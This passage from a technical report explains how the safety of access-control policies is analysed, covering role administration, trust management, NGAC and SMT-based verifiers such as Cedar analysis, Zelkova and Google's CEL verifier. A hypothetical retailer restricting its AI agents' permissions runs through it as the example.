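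Li and Tripunitara analyse a version in which a condition can require a role but not the absence of one. Questions that compare a role with a fixed list of users, such as "can support agent 417 ever become an auditor?", take polynomial time to answer. Questions that compare two groups that both change, such as "will every auditor always be a member of the reporting team?", are harder. They are coNP-complete if administrators can revoke roles as well as assign them.

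In *Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2005) allow conditions that require the absence of a role, and mutually exclusive roles, which nobody may hold at the same time. Even the simple question of whether a given user can reach a given role is then PSPACE-complete. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues also prove that this question is PSPACE-complete, and connect it to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

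Conditions with "not" make the search much harder because an agent may have to give up a role and regain it later. Suppose that only agents in both auditing and payroll can become approvers, and that an agent can join auditing only if it is not in payroll. An agent already in payroll can still become an approver, but it must first leave payroll, join auditing and return to payroll. Each such rule can add a detour, and detours can contain further detours, so the shortest route to a role may have exponentially many steps.

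Jha and colleagues examined which features cause the difficulty:

- If nobody can revoke a role, the problem drops to NP-complete. An agent can then join each role at most once, so no route has more steps than there are roles.
- If conditions only require roles and no roles are mutually exclusive, the problem takes linear time. Having more roles never hurts in this case, so the algorithm simply adds every role it can until there are none left to add.
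- If assignment rules have no conditions at all, the problem takes polynomial time even with revocation and mutually exclusive roles. The role system in Oracle's database was of this kind.

The features that slow the analysis are also useful for security. If the retailer has even one rule that separates preparing wages from approving them, the linear-time case no longer applies to it.

However, the worst case may be tolerable for a company of this size. URA97 assumes that roles with administrative powers are separate from ordinary roles, so no assignment can create a new administrator. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* explains that this assumption greatly simplifies the analysis, because a program can follow one user at a time. With 20 roles, one agent has about a million possible combinations of roles, which a computer can search easily. Without the assumption,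 the simple method has to follow every agent at once, and 3,000 agents have 2^60,000 possible combinations. The retailer therefore has a strong reason not to let any agent give another agent a role with administrative powers.

Experiments also give some grounds for optimism. Jha and colleagues tested a model checker, which explores the possible states of a system, and a logic programming system. They first removed assignment rules that could never apply or were irrelevant to the question. They found that both tools could then solve problems of nontrivial size in reasonable time on an ordinary 2005 workstation. Logic programming was faster on small problems, and model checking handled larger ones better. But they report only seven problems, all written by hand or generated at random, so the results are weak evidence about the rules real companies use.

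Replacing roles with more general attributes, such as department or clearance level, doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) reports that Jin and colleagues found the corresponding question for user attributes to be PSPACE-complete in general, with polynomial-time algorithms for some restricted cases.

### Trust between organizations

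Sometimes no single organization controls all the rules. A retailer may accept a delivery company's word on who its drivers are, and the delivery company can change its list at any time. Researchers call this arrangement trust management. Each party publishes statements about who belongs to its own roles, and access depends on all the statements together.

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough's *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* describes a company whose system administrator gives managers access to a resource. Managers can pass the access on, but only to employees. The human resources department decides who the managers and programmers are, and both groups count as employees. Alice is a manager, and Bob and Carl are programmers. Alice has given Bob access, so they can both use the resource, but Carl can't.

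To analyse future changes, the officer first has to decide whose changes to consider. Li and colleagues represent this choice by marking some roles as unable to grow and some as unable to shrink. In the example, the administrator's roles can neither grow nor shrink, but human resources can appoint new managers and hire or dismiss programmers. The people in charge of a restricted role can still change it, but they have agreed to run the analysis first and to drop the change if the answer is unacceptable. Unrestricted roles may change in any way at any time, and the analysis covers every possible result.

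This would give the retailer more freedom than letting only its staff edit permissions. Staff could keep control of the payroll rules and repeat the analysis whenever they edit them, while agents change the membership of less sensitive groups without asking. Someone still has to be trusted, as Li and Tripunitara acknowledge about their similar method for roles, but the analysis shows exactly whom the retailer is relying on.

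Simple safety, the question of whether a particular outsider could ever get access, can be decided efficiently, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of statements. Additional statements can add members to roles but never remove them, so the algorithm lets every unrestricted role grow as far as it can and then checks whether the outsider has access.

But the answer to a simple safety question is often useless. Eve, an enemy of the company, could get access because human resources could appoint her as a manager. Li and colleagues call simple safety "quite unnatural", since the company would have to list everyone who should never have access, and such a list has no end. It is more useful to ask whether everyone with access will always be an employee, which is a containment question. In the example the answer is yes, so Eve could get access only by joining the company. Anyone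 with access is either a manager, and therefore an employee, or someone who received access from a manager on condition of being an employee.

Containment costs more because there is no single worst case to check. Adding a member to the access role could break the guarantee, and so could removing one from the list of employees. The cost depends on what the statements can express:

- With only direct membership and inclusion of one role in another, containment takes polynomial time.
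- With intersections as well, such as "in the delegated group and also an employee", it is coNP-complete.
- With linked roles instead of intersections, such as "anyone to whom one of my managers has given access", it is PSPACE-complete.
- With both intersections and linked roles, it is still decidable, but Li and colleagues could show only that any counterexample need be at most exponentially large.

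The company in the example uses both intersections and linked roles, so its policy belongs to the class that takes the most computation to analyze, but a few lines of reasoning are enough to answer the question. Li and colleagues suggest approximate methods for cases like this and leave it to later work to determine how often these methods succeed.

All these questions are decidable even though new principals can appear without limit. Li and colleagues think the main reason is that every statement has one of a few fixed forms.

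### Next Generation Access Control

In the Next Generation Access Control graph, a path gives a user a right over a resource only if it includes an association, which is an arrow labelled with that right. For example, support agent 417 might belong to a support team that has a read association with order records, and a particular order might belong to those records.

In this graph, the leak through the auditors group is a path that two commands complete. One adds an arrow from support agent 417 to the auditors, and the other adds a read association from the auditors to payroll. Each command performs a single operation, as the analysis requires.

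Tan and colleagues call a system safe if no sequence of commands gives any user a right over any resource that the user lacked at the start. This definition is very strict: a retailer's system is unsafe if it may one day let a scheduling agent read one more order. However, their algorithm tests each combination of user, resource and right separately, so an officer could run it only for the payroll file. They also define access only by whether a path exists and ignore the standard's prohibitions, so the analysis may report access that a real system would refuse.

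They prove that the question is coNP-complete by translating into it the well-known puzzle of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Each choice of colour becomes an arrow, and arrows for clashing colours cannot exist together. A path to the resource then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Their algorithm lists every set of compatible arrows to which no other arrow can be added, and searches each one for a path. It can skip the smaller sets within these because extra arrows never break a path. The number of sets depends on which attributes are mutually exclusive. If each of 20 agents can be only one of preparer, authorizer or auditor, these choices alone produce 3^20 sets, or about 3.5 billion. That is far fewer than the roughly 10^18 subsets of the 60 arrows, but 3,000 agents would still produce too many sets to search. Groups of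 three exclusive attributes are the worst possible case. Tan and colleagues haven't yet tried the algorithm on real or synthetic data, so it is unclear how often practical policies come close to that worst case.

### Which model suits which agents?

The last column of the table is a judgement rather than a result from the papers, which are not about AI agents. The judgement depends on how the agents on a platform can change permissions and whether a gateway could enforce the model's restrictions.

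| Model | Can principals be created? | Can rights be revoked? | Cost of the safety question | Agents it could describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-grant | Yes, without limit | Only by the holder | Linear time | Agents that share credentials freely |
| Typed matrix with acyclic creation | Yes, in a fixed order of types | Yes, if someone can grant the right again | NP-hard; polynomial with at most three parameters per command | Orchestrators that start workers of known types |
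| Role administration, all features | No | Yes | PSPACE-complete | A fixed fleet with changing teams and separated duties |
| Role administration, required roles only | No | Yes | Linear time | A fixed fleet with changing teams but no separated duties |
| Trust management | Yes, by naming them in a statement | Yes, unless the role cannot shrink | Cubic time for simple safety; more for most kinds of containment | Agents that belong to several companies |
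| Next Generation Access Control, one operation per command | Yes, from a finite supply | Yes | coNP-complete | A fleet of limited size with separated duties |

The typed matrix seems the best match for agents that start other agents. A gateway can enforce the order of creation by refusing any request to create an agent of the wrong type, without knowing the agent's purpose. An orchestrator can write a new prompt for every worker without affecting the analysis, because the prompt changes what the worker tries to do, not which commands apply to it. The model no longer fits if agents can define new types.

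Take-grant is too pessimistic for most purposes, but it could serve as a quick first check. If its four rules cover every way rights can move on the real platform, the check is sound but not complete. Engineers could then use a more precise model to find out whether a reported leak is a false alarm.

Role administration fits the retailer's current fleet of 12 kinds of agent, as long as people create the agents and software only moves them between teams. Trust management becomes relevant once the retailer's purchasing agents deal with suppliers' agents, because the retailer can't restrict how suppliers run their own lists.

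All six rows assume that agents cannot add new kinds of command. An agent may add an auditor, for example, but the gateway must stop it from writing a new command for adding auditors.

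## How does a solver check a policy against every possible request?

A single fixed policy is much easier to check than a system of changing permissions, because its rules are already close to a logical formula. Software can translate the rules into a formula and pass it to an SMT solver. Most of the difficulty comes from the data that real rules refer to, such as file names, dates, lists, and nested groups.

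### From rules to a formula

The retailer's two refund rules could look like this in Cedar, with the amount in cents and the age of the order in days:

```
permit (principal in Team::"support", action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 20000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.orderAge > 90 };
```

Each rule becomes a formula that is true for the requests the rule matches. If a policy has permit rules P1, P2 and so on, and forbid rules F1, F2 and so on, the formula for the whole policy is:

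```
allowed = (P1 or P2 or ...) and not (F1 or F2 or ...)
```

Deny by default needs no separate treatment, because the formula is false whenever no permit rule matches. For the two refund rules, the formula is:

```
allowed = support and refund and amount <= 20000
          and not (refund and age > 90)
```

Here "support" means the principal is in the support team, and "refund" means the action is issuing a refund. The last part simplifies to "age <= 90" because the formula already requires the action to be a refund.

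For enforcement, the gateway fills in the values from one actual request and works out whether the formula is true. For policy analysis, the software leaves the values unknown and adds the opposite of the invariant. To test the invariant that no agent can refund an order more than 180 days old, it asks the solver for values that make this true:

```
allowed and refund and age > 180
```

A typical solver first treats each comparison as a yes-or-no unknown and looks for a combination of answers that would make the whole formula true. An arithmetic component then checks whether any numbers fit that combination. Here the age would have to be at most 90 and more than 180. No number fits, so the solver rules out every agent, order and amount at once, and the invariant holds.

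### A change to the refund rule

Suppose the retailer wants to allow small goodwill refunds, of up to $50, on orders up to 120 days old. An editor adds a condition to the forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.orderAge > 90 && context.amount > 5000 };
```

The forbid rule is an exception to the permit rule, and the new condition narrows it. After simplification, the two policies are:

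```
old = support and refund and amount <= 20000 and age <= 90

new = support and refund and amount <= 20000
      and (age <= 90 or amount <= 5000)
```

To find out what the edit newly allows, the officer asks for a request that satisfies "new and not old". The answer follows in three steps:

1. The new policy allows the request, so it must come from a support agent and ask for a refund of at most $200.
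2. The old policy denies it. Since the request meets all the old policy's other conditions, the order must be more than 90 days old.
3. The new policy allows a refund on such an order only if the amount is at most $50.

The solver might return a request by support agent 417 to refund $40 on an order that is 400 days old. The old policy denies it because the order is more than 90 days old. The new policy allows it because the forbid rule now applies only above $50. The editor forgot the 120-day limit, and allowing the request also breaks the invariant about orders more than 180 days old.

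The officer can also ask the reverse question, "old and not new", which looks for a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies. No such request exists, because the old policy allows refunds only on orders up to 90 days old and the new forbid rule never matches those orders. The new policy is therefore more permissive than the old one.

The editor now adds a second forbid rule for orders more than 120 days old. If the officer repeats the first comparison, the solver may return a $40 refund on a 100-day-old order, which is what the retailer wanted. But one acceptable example doesn't show that every newly allowed request is acceptable. The officer can exclude the intended ones and ask again:

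```
new and not old and not (amount <= 5000 and age <= 120)
```

This time no values work, so the edit allows nothing beyond what the retailer wanted.

A solver doesn't distinguish plausible requests from implausible ones. It could also have returned a refund of minus one cent, because neither rule sets a lower limit and Cedar's numbers can be negative. If the refund service would charge the customer's card for a negative refund, the officer has found a real gap. If the service rejects negative amounts, the officer can add that as an assumption.

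The translation also has to reproduce how the policy language handles errors. Suppose another permit rule had no limit, and the retailer relied on a forbid rule to block refunds when the amount plus the shipping cost exceeds $200. An agent could request a refund of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 cents, the largest number Cedar can hold, with one cent for shipping. The addition would overflow and cause an error. *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar ignores rules that produce errors, so it would skip the forbid rule and allow a refund of about $92 quadrillion. If the translation used ordinary arithmetic, the solver would miss this request and wrongly report that the policy is safe. Cutler and colleagues therefore give each translated expression an extra possible result for errors, and a rule matches only if its result is "true".

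Comparing policies request by request works because Cedar decides each request on its own. This comparison can mislead when a call uses up a permission. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, on a system that checks the permissions in that order. An editor widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, so the edit blocks legitimate work. The agent can also delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow.

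### Margrave and decision diagrams

Researchers compared policies this way before SMT solvers became the usual tool. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that checks policies written in a standard language called XACML. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, which is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, such as "is the role faculty?" and "is the action assign?". Each path ends in permit, deny or not applicable. Margrave merges identical parts of the diagram and leaves out questions that don't affect the result. In the worst case, the diagram still grows exponentially with the number of questions, but in practice it is often far smaller.

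The main example Fisler and colleagues use is a university policy that lets students receive final grades and faculty assign them. One property to check is that no student can assign a final grade. Margrave found a counterexample in which a single request asked both to receive a grade and to assign one, since XACML lets a request contain several actions. After they excluded such requests, Margrave found another counterexample, in which one person was both a student and a faculty member. They ruled that out by also assuming that no one is both. The policy's author might not have thought of either case.

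Margrave can also list the effects of an edit when nobody has written down any properties to check. In one version of the example, a careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly allowed combinations, four of which involve final grades. An administrator who expected the edit to affect only internal grades would notice the mistake. Such a list is more informative than a single counterexample, and it suits a company that hasn't yet decided which properties its policy must always satisfy.

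Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the policy of a working system for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables and produced a diagram with 1,268 nodes. Loading the policy took about two seconds, and checking each of 12 properties then took too little time to measure with a millisecond clock.

These speeds applied to a restricted part of XACML that excluded complex conditions and different types of data. Margrave could have checked which of the retailer's 12 kinds of agent may use which tool, but not the $200 or 90-day limits.

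### Zelkova and the AWS access language

AWS customers control access to AWS resources, such as stored files and message queues, with a policy language older than Cedar. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers. The language combines allow and deny statements the same way Cedar does, so the overall formula has the same form. But nearly every value in these policies is text, including the names of users, actions and files, and the names can contain wildcards.

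Suppose the retailer lets all its agents read files whose names match `reports/*`, where the star stands for any number of characters. The officer wants to prove that no support agent can read a file with "payroll" in its name. Zelkova would translate the pattern into "the name begins with `reports/`". The solver would then look for a name that also contains "payroll", and could return `reports/payroll`. The retailer may not have a file with that name yet, but the payroll team could create one later.

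To match the pattern `ab*bc`, a name must begin with `ab`, end with `bc`, and contain at least two b's. Zelkova therefore adds a condition that excludes `abc`, which has the right beginning and ending but only one b. When a pattern has more than two stars, a name must also contain the pieces of text between the stars in the right order. For these patterns, and for those with a question mark, which stands for exactly one character, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns.

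AWS statements can also contain conditions about the request, such as the network it came from. Zelkova represents each of these facts with two unknowns, one for whether the request includes the fact and one for its value. Backes and colleagues show why this matters with two policies for a message queue. Both appear to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`:

```
first policy:   source exists and source = mytopic
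second policy:  if source exists, then source = mytopic
```

A message with no source satisfies the second condition, so anyone can write to the queue. In the AWS language, the two policies differ only by the prefix `ForAllValues` on one operator.

The solver treats each network address as a string of bits. The range `11.22.33.0/24` fixes the first 24 bits of an address, and `11.22.0.0/16` fixes only the first 16, to the same values. The solver can therefore prove, without listing any addresses, that every address in the first range is also in the second.

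Zelkova users write an invariant in the same language as other policies, as a boundary policy that allows everything the invariant permits. If only payroll agents may read payroll, the boundary policy would allow payroll agents to read payroll and allow everyone to do everything else. Zelkova then compares the real policy with the boundary policy, and the invariant holds if the real policy is less permissive or equally permissive. A boundary policy can also set the minimum that the real policy must allow, so the retailer could check that payroll agents can always read the file they need.

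Backes and colleagues compare two example policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Policy Y allows everything that policy X does, but it also lets students open the class roster. Worse, it lets strangers read the answers, because its deny statement mentions only students.

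Given two policies, Zelkova determines whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It returns "unknown" if it can't translate part of a policy or the solvers run out of time. Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so some policies could take impractically long to check, but Backes and colleagues report that 99% of questions took less than 160 milliseconds.

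Torlak (2026) writes in *SymCert* that Zelkova is sound but not complete, so it may raise false alarms. In 2018 it also didn't show users a request that explained its verdict, so a user told that a policy had failed would have had to read the policy to find out why. Backes and colleagues listed showing such a request as future work.

### A language designed for the solver

Zelkova's engineers had to work with an existing policy language. Cutler and colleagues instead designed Cedar together with its translation into formulas, and left out features that a solver couldn't handle. Cedar rules have no general loops, cannot change data and keep no state between requests. Every evaluation therefore ends, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. A formula can represent a rule directly, without modelling a computation of unknown length.

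The translation also depends on a schema, which declares the types of data in the application. The retailer's schema for refunds might be:

```
entity Team;
entity Agent in [Team];
entity Order;
action issueRefund appliesTo {
  principal: Agent, resource: Order,
  context: { amount: Long, orderAge: Long }
};
```

This specifies for the translator that a refund request always comes from an agent, concerns an order and includes two whole numbers. The software runs the query separately for each permitted combination of action, principal type and resource type, so the type of every value is known in advance.

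The schema doesn't specify who belongs to which team, so the solver can choose any membership, just as it can choose any amount. A proof therefore covers every possible membership. This also partly answers the safety question. Once the officer has proved an invariant, no series of moves in and out of the auditors group can break it. The officer needs a new proof only if the rules or the schema change.

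This guarantee is cautious, because the solver may choose a membership that no series of moves could produce. If auditors may read payroll, the invariant "no support agent can read payroll" fails, since the solver can put one agent in both groups. The retailer could make the invariant hold by adding a rule that forbids the support team from reading payroll. But an agent that moves from the support team to the auditors could still read the file, because it would no longer count as a support agent. Giving support agents their own entity type would be safer, because the type is part of an entity's identifier in Cedar and doesn't change when an agent moves between groups.

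Cutler and colleagues had a problem with the solver's freedom to choose groups, because it could choose ones that Cedar doesn't allow. In Cedar, one team can be inside another, but two teams can never be inside each other. Without this rule, the solver could return a counterexample with circular teams, which would be a false alarm. Adding the statement "for every team, the team is not inside itself", along with a similar one about chains of teams, would prevent this, but statements that begin with "for every" can make the problem undecidable. The solver may then run out of time or give no answer.

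Cutler and colleagues' solution relies on a rule being able to examine only a limited number of entities, namely the ones it names, the principal and resource, and any that it reaches through their attributes. They call this set the footprint. For a rule about two named teams, the solver needs only a few plain statements about those teams, because the rest of the hierarchy cannot affect the result. With this method, the solver finds no difference between two policies exactly when they agree on every well-formed input.

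Cutler and colleagues proved this on paper. Torlak later pointed out that the proof covered only part of the language and that the work gave no method for turning the solver's answer into a usable counterexample. Such a method is needed because the answer can assign groups to infinitely many possible agents, while a real system has a finite number. *SymCert* keeps the group memberships in the footprint, treats every other entity as belonging to no group, and extracts a finite request with the data it needs. It also provides proofs for the full Cedar language, written in Lean so that a computer checks each step.

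The proofs took 505 hours, and the programs they cover took 158. Torlak reports that the work caught subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct, and they cover only the Lean version of the software. AWS runs a version written in Rust and compares the two every day on many random inputs, so an officer who uses the production tool relies on those tests as well as the proofs and the solver.

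Torlak also ran the Lean version on eight example applications. For each application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. In three of the applications, the tool found rules that were redundant or had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests. AWS offers comparisons of this kind in a command-line program called Cedar Analysis.

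The guarantee applies only to policies that match their schema. Validation checks for this match, but according to Cedar's documentation it is optional, and a policy can run without passing it. The retailer would need to require every policy to pass validation before use.

### What policy authors give up

Cedar's restrictions exclude some ordinary rules. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) gives the example of allowing access only if every port number in a list is at least 8000. The retailer might similarly want to allow an automatic refund only if every item in the order cost less than $500. Cedar can check whether a list contains a particular value, but it can't apply a comparison to every member of a list whose length it doesn't know in advance.

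Cedar's developers accepted a proposal for this feature in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024, because even a revised version was impossible to analyse reliably. They considered allowing comparisons only with fixed values, which would have covered the $500 rule, but doubted that this would be useful enough.

The retailer can work around this by having the gateway find the most expensive item and include its price in the request. The rule then needs only one comparison. But ordinary code now makes part of the authorization decision, and the solver doesn't check that code. If the code overlooks an item, the proof about the policy is still correct, but the gateway may allow a refund it should have denied.

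Dates cause a similar difficulty. *Datetime Extension* (2024), by the GitHub users apg and khieta, at first proposed dates with separate fields for the year, month, day and so on. One of Cedar's designers objected that the solver would need extra formulas to exclude impossible dates, covering month lengths and leap years for every date in a policy. Since Cedar allows lists of dates, the formulas would also need "for every" statements. The designer thought the formulas would be too complicated in practice even without such lists.

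The developers chose to represent a date as the number of milliseconds from a fixed starting point. Rules can compare two dates or add a length of time, but they cannot extract the month. If payroll agents may open the payroll file only in the last three days of a month, the gateway has to calculate how many days are left. The gateway also has to track anything that depends on past events. For example, a limit of three refunds per customer per day works only if the gateway keeps the count.

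Cutler and colleagues argue that Cedar is still expressive enough for common uses. They rewrote two example applications from OpenFGA, another authorization system, and translated a set of sample AWS policies by hand without much trouble. For one of the applications, modelled on GitHub, they simplified the rules about who can own a repository. These examples are reasonable evidence that Cedar is expressive enough for typical web applications, but the researchers chose them themselves, and none involved AI agents.

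Rego, another popular policy language, instead lets authors define their own data hierarchies and ways of combining decisions. Cutler and colleagues expect that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. Rego is based on a language called Datalog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they always give the same result. A tool could still compare simple Rego policies, such as the retailer's two refund rules.

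### Google's verifier for a richer language

In August 2026 Google released a verifier for its Common Expression Language (CEL), which lets authors test the members of a list against a condition they write. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the verifier as a check on policies that AI agents write or edit. Such a policy may pass all the existing tests but fail on other inputs. The verifier translates CEL for the SMT solver Z3 and can test whether two expressions are equivalent, whether an expression is always true, and whether a policy satisfies an invariant.

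One of Google's examples is an edit that loses a pair of brackets. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production. The new version is:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier returns a non-production request for port 443 as the counterexample.

In another example, the invariant is that a request must fail if it has no approval and comes from someone who isn't an administrator. The policy identifies administrators with a general operator that tests whether any member of a list meets a condition, in this case whether any of the user's groups is named "admin". The verifier finds that the policy admits a privileged program into production without approval, and the counterexample includes an empty list of groups. Cedar can also check a list for one particular name, but its developers rejected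 the general operator.

This freedom makes the answers less certain. The verifier examines nested data, such as lists inside lists, only to a depth that the user sets. Google doesn't state whether the verdict "Verified" also covers more deeply nested data. If the verdict doesn't, a verified policy could still have a counterexample beyond the limit. Backes and colleagues called an earlier analysis of XACML policies unsound because it searched only up to a fixed bound. The limit hardly matters for the retailer's refund rule, which uses two numbers and a team, but it could matter for a purchasing rule about orders that contain bundles of other bundles.

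CEL policies can also call functions that a company wrote itself. For example, the retailer might forbid refunds when its own function scores a customer's fraud risk above 80. The solver has no description of how the function works, so it could assign a customer any score and report a violation that can never happen. The verifier labels such results "Inconclusive", so Google claims that every violation the verifier does report is real and reproducible.

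An "Inconclusive" result is better than a false alarm, but a person still has to do the checking. If the retailer used its fraud function in only one rule, the officer could examine that rule by hand. But if most of the refund rules depended on it, the verifier would leave many important questions unanswered, and the officer would have to go back to reading policies line by line.

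## What has a decade of industrial use shown?

AWS has the longest public record of testing whether solvers can handle the rules that real companies write. It has run Zelkova since about 2017, on policies that its customers wrote mostly for people and ordinary software.

Better solvers could not make Zelkova easy to use. A customer still had to work out which property mattered, write it as a Zelkova query and interpret the result. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, write that this took considerable technical sophistication. AWS therefore began to pose the queries for its customers, a decision that Rungta (2022), in *A billion SMT queries a day*, calls the key innovation.

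### Blocking public access to files

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, stores files in buckets, each of which can have its own policy. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, new buckets are private by default, but users can change that. S3 Block Public Access uses Zelkova to check whether a bucket's policy grants access to the public. If the retailer turns this control on and an employee tries to attach a policy that would open a bucket of invoices to everyone, S3 rejects the policy. Administrators can apply the control to one bucket, an account or an entire organization.

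Defining "public" is harder than it looks. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows access to everybody and then denies it to anyone outside one organization, so the policy is not public. The software infers that the customer trusts that organization and looks for any access beyond it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a policy as restricted when it allows every internet address except one, which makes it public for all practical purposes. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (2024) explains that Zelkova therefore also treats a policy as public if it allows more than a certain number of addresses. Solvers are built to find one solution, not to count solutions, so the researchers found two ways to express the limit as a formula that needs only one call to a solver. With this method, Zelkova could tell whether a policy was public in less than three seconds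 for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

S3 handles millions of requests per second, which is far too many for a solver. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reduces each policy to the part that could give access to untrusted parties. The system can then usually confirm from the policy's text alone that it is safe, without calling a solver. By 2020 it was analysing millions of policies a day.

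### From a policy to a short list of findings

IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on 2 December 2019, covers more kinds of resource, such as encryption keys, and looks for access from other accounts. Companies often share resources on purpose, so simply reporting that outsiders have access would be of little use. The service instead reports who has access in a short list of statements called findings, and the customer decides whether each one is acceptable, without having to write a specification first.

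Suppose the retailer has a bucket of delivery records with three rules, which follow the structure of an example by Backes and colleagues:

- Allow requests from the office network or the warehouse network.
- Allow requests from the courier company.
- Deny requests from the warehouse network unless they come from the retailer itself.

The policy mentions only two networks and two organizations, so the analysis can treat all others alike:

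| | Retailer | Courier | Other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office network** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Warehouse network** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

The service could report the five allowed cells, but a policy with more kinds of conditions would need a much larger table. Backes and colleagues' method, stratified abstraction, starts with the broadest possible statement and narrows it only when necessary. At each step, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that fits the current statement but none of the narrower ones. If so, it keeps the statement as a finding.

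1. The algorithm starts with "anyone, from any network". The only requests that fit no narrower statement come from another organization on another network, and the policy denies them. The algorithm therefore splits the statement into four: anyone on the office network, anyone on the warehouse network, the retailer from any network, and the courier from any network.
2. It keeps "anyone on the office network", because the policy allows other organizations there. It keeps "the courier from any network" for a similar reason. The other two statements are too broad.
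3. The only narrower statement that these findings don't already cover is "the retailer on the warehouse network". The policy allows this, so it becomes the third finding.

This took six queries instead of nine, and the officer has three statements to read instead of five. Together they cover every request the policy allows, so if the officer accepts all three, the whole policy is acceptable. However, a finding can overstate access. The one about the courier includes requests from the warehouse network, which the policy denies.

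To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues randomly drew 1,387 policies in real use. They set aside 1,222 that had fewer than 10 possible findings, which suggests that most real policies are simple. The other 165 had a median length of 91 lines. For all but one of them, the algorithm took less than 0.43 seconds per finding, and for 64% it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. The researchers didn't test whether people who read the findings made better decisions.

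Access Analyzer repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes. Customers can archive a finding if they intended the access, or edit the policy to remove the access. AWS later let customers preview findings before a change takes effect and write rules that archive expected findings automatically. These rules save time, but a rule that is too broad would also hide unintended access.

A search for outsiders doesn't help with an invariant like "no support agent can read payroll", because the retailer's support agents are insiders. AWS also offers custom policy checks, including one for whether a policy grants particular access and, since July 2024, one for whether it grants public access. With custom checks, customers again have to decide what to check for.

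### A billion queries a day

Five years after its launch, Zelkova was processing over a billion solver queries a day, according to SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, the abstract of a conference talk. Rungta's 2022 talk has the same figure in its title.

Later totals cover more than access policies. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* gave a similar number in 2023 for all of AWS, including checks on code and hardware. More recently, Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported about a billion calls a day to a single solver, cvc5, which serves Access Analyzer as well as a tool that checks text against company policies and one that generates software tests. It is therefore unclear how much policy analysis has grown since 2022. A query is also a small unit, since the delivery records alone took six queries.

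*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, reports that the AWS engine that decides actual requests handles over a billion calls a second.

Zelkova sends each query to several solvers at once and uses the first answer. According to Rungta, in 2022 the solvers were Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5, and one that AWS built, and answers took between a couple of hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds. Running several solvers helps because slightly different queries can take very different times, and one solver may quickly answer a query that another can't. But it doesn't protect against wrong answers, since Zelkova doesn't wait to compare the solvers' results.

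AWS learned how sensitive the system was to a change of solver when it tried to replace CVC4 with cvc5. Its engineers compared the two on about 15,000 queries, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on some that CVC4 had answered.

If the solver times out, Block Public Access classifies the bucket as public. This is the cautious choice, but it means that a solver upgrade could, by causing a timeout, have blocked legitimate users from a private bucket although nobody had changed its policy.

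The engineers traced the timeouts to a simplification rule that someone had disabled in cvc5, and its developers turned the rule back on. Even then, cvc5 took two seconds on many easy queries that CVC4 answered in one, and customers have to wait for the answer when they save a policy. AWS therefore kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on cvc5, told Amazon Science that a change to a solver's code makes it do better about 80% of the time and worse the other 20%.

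The retailer would need a similar default at its gateway, so that an edit doesn't take effect if its analysis times out. Payroll would stay closed, but an urgent, harmless edit might have to wait until an engineer found out why the solver was slow.

### Testing Cedar against a model

A correct proof about a policy is of little use if the gateway's software applies the policy wrongly. Cedar's developers reduce this risk with what they call verification-guided development. They prove properties of the Lean version, a simple model, and compare the Rust production code with it on millions of random policies and requests. *How We Built Cedar* reports that the model has about 1,700 lines and the production code about 15,700, which include optimizations and other parts that the model omits.

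The developers proved seven properties of the model. One is that forbid always overrides permit. Another is that Cedar can save time by looking only at the rules relevant to a request, because this never changes the decision. They also tested some properties directly on the production code, including parts that have no model. Each method found different bugs:

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
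| Writing the proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the model with the production code | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a text differently |
| Testing properties of the production code | 11 | The formatter deleted comments from policies |

The bug about text length arose because "length" can mean the number of bytes a computer uses to store a text, the number of codes that represent it or the number of characters a reader sees, and these numbers can differ. The developers dropped the feature because they decided it confused people more than it helped them.

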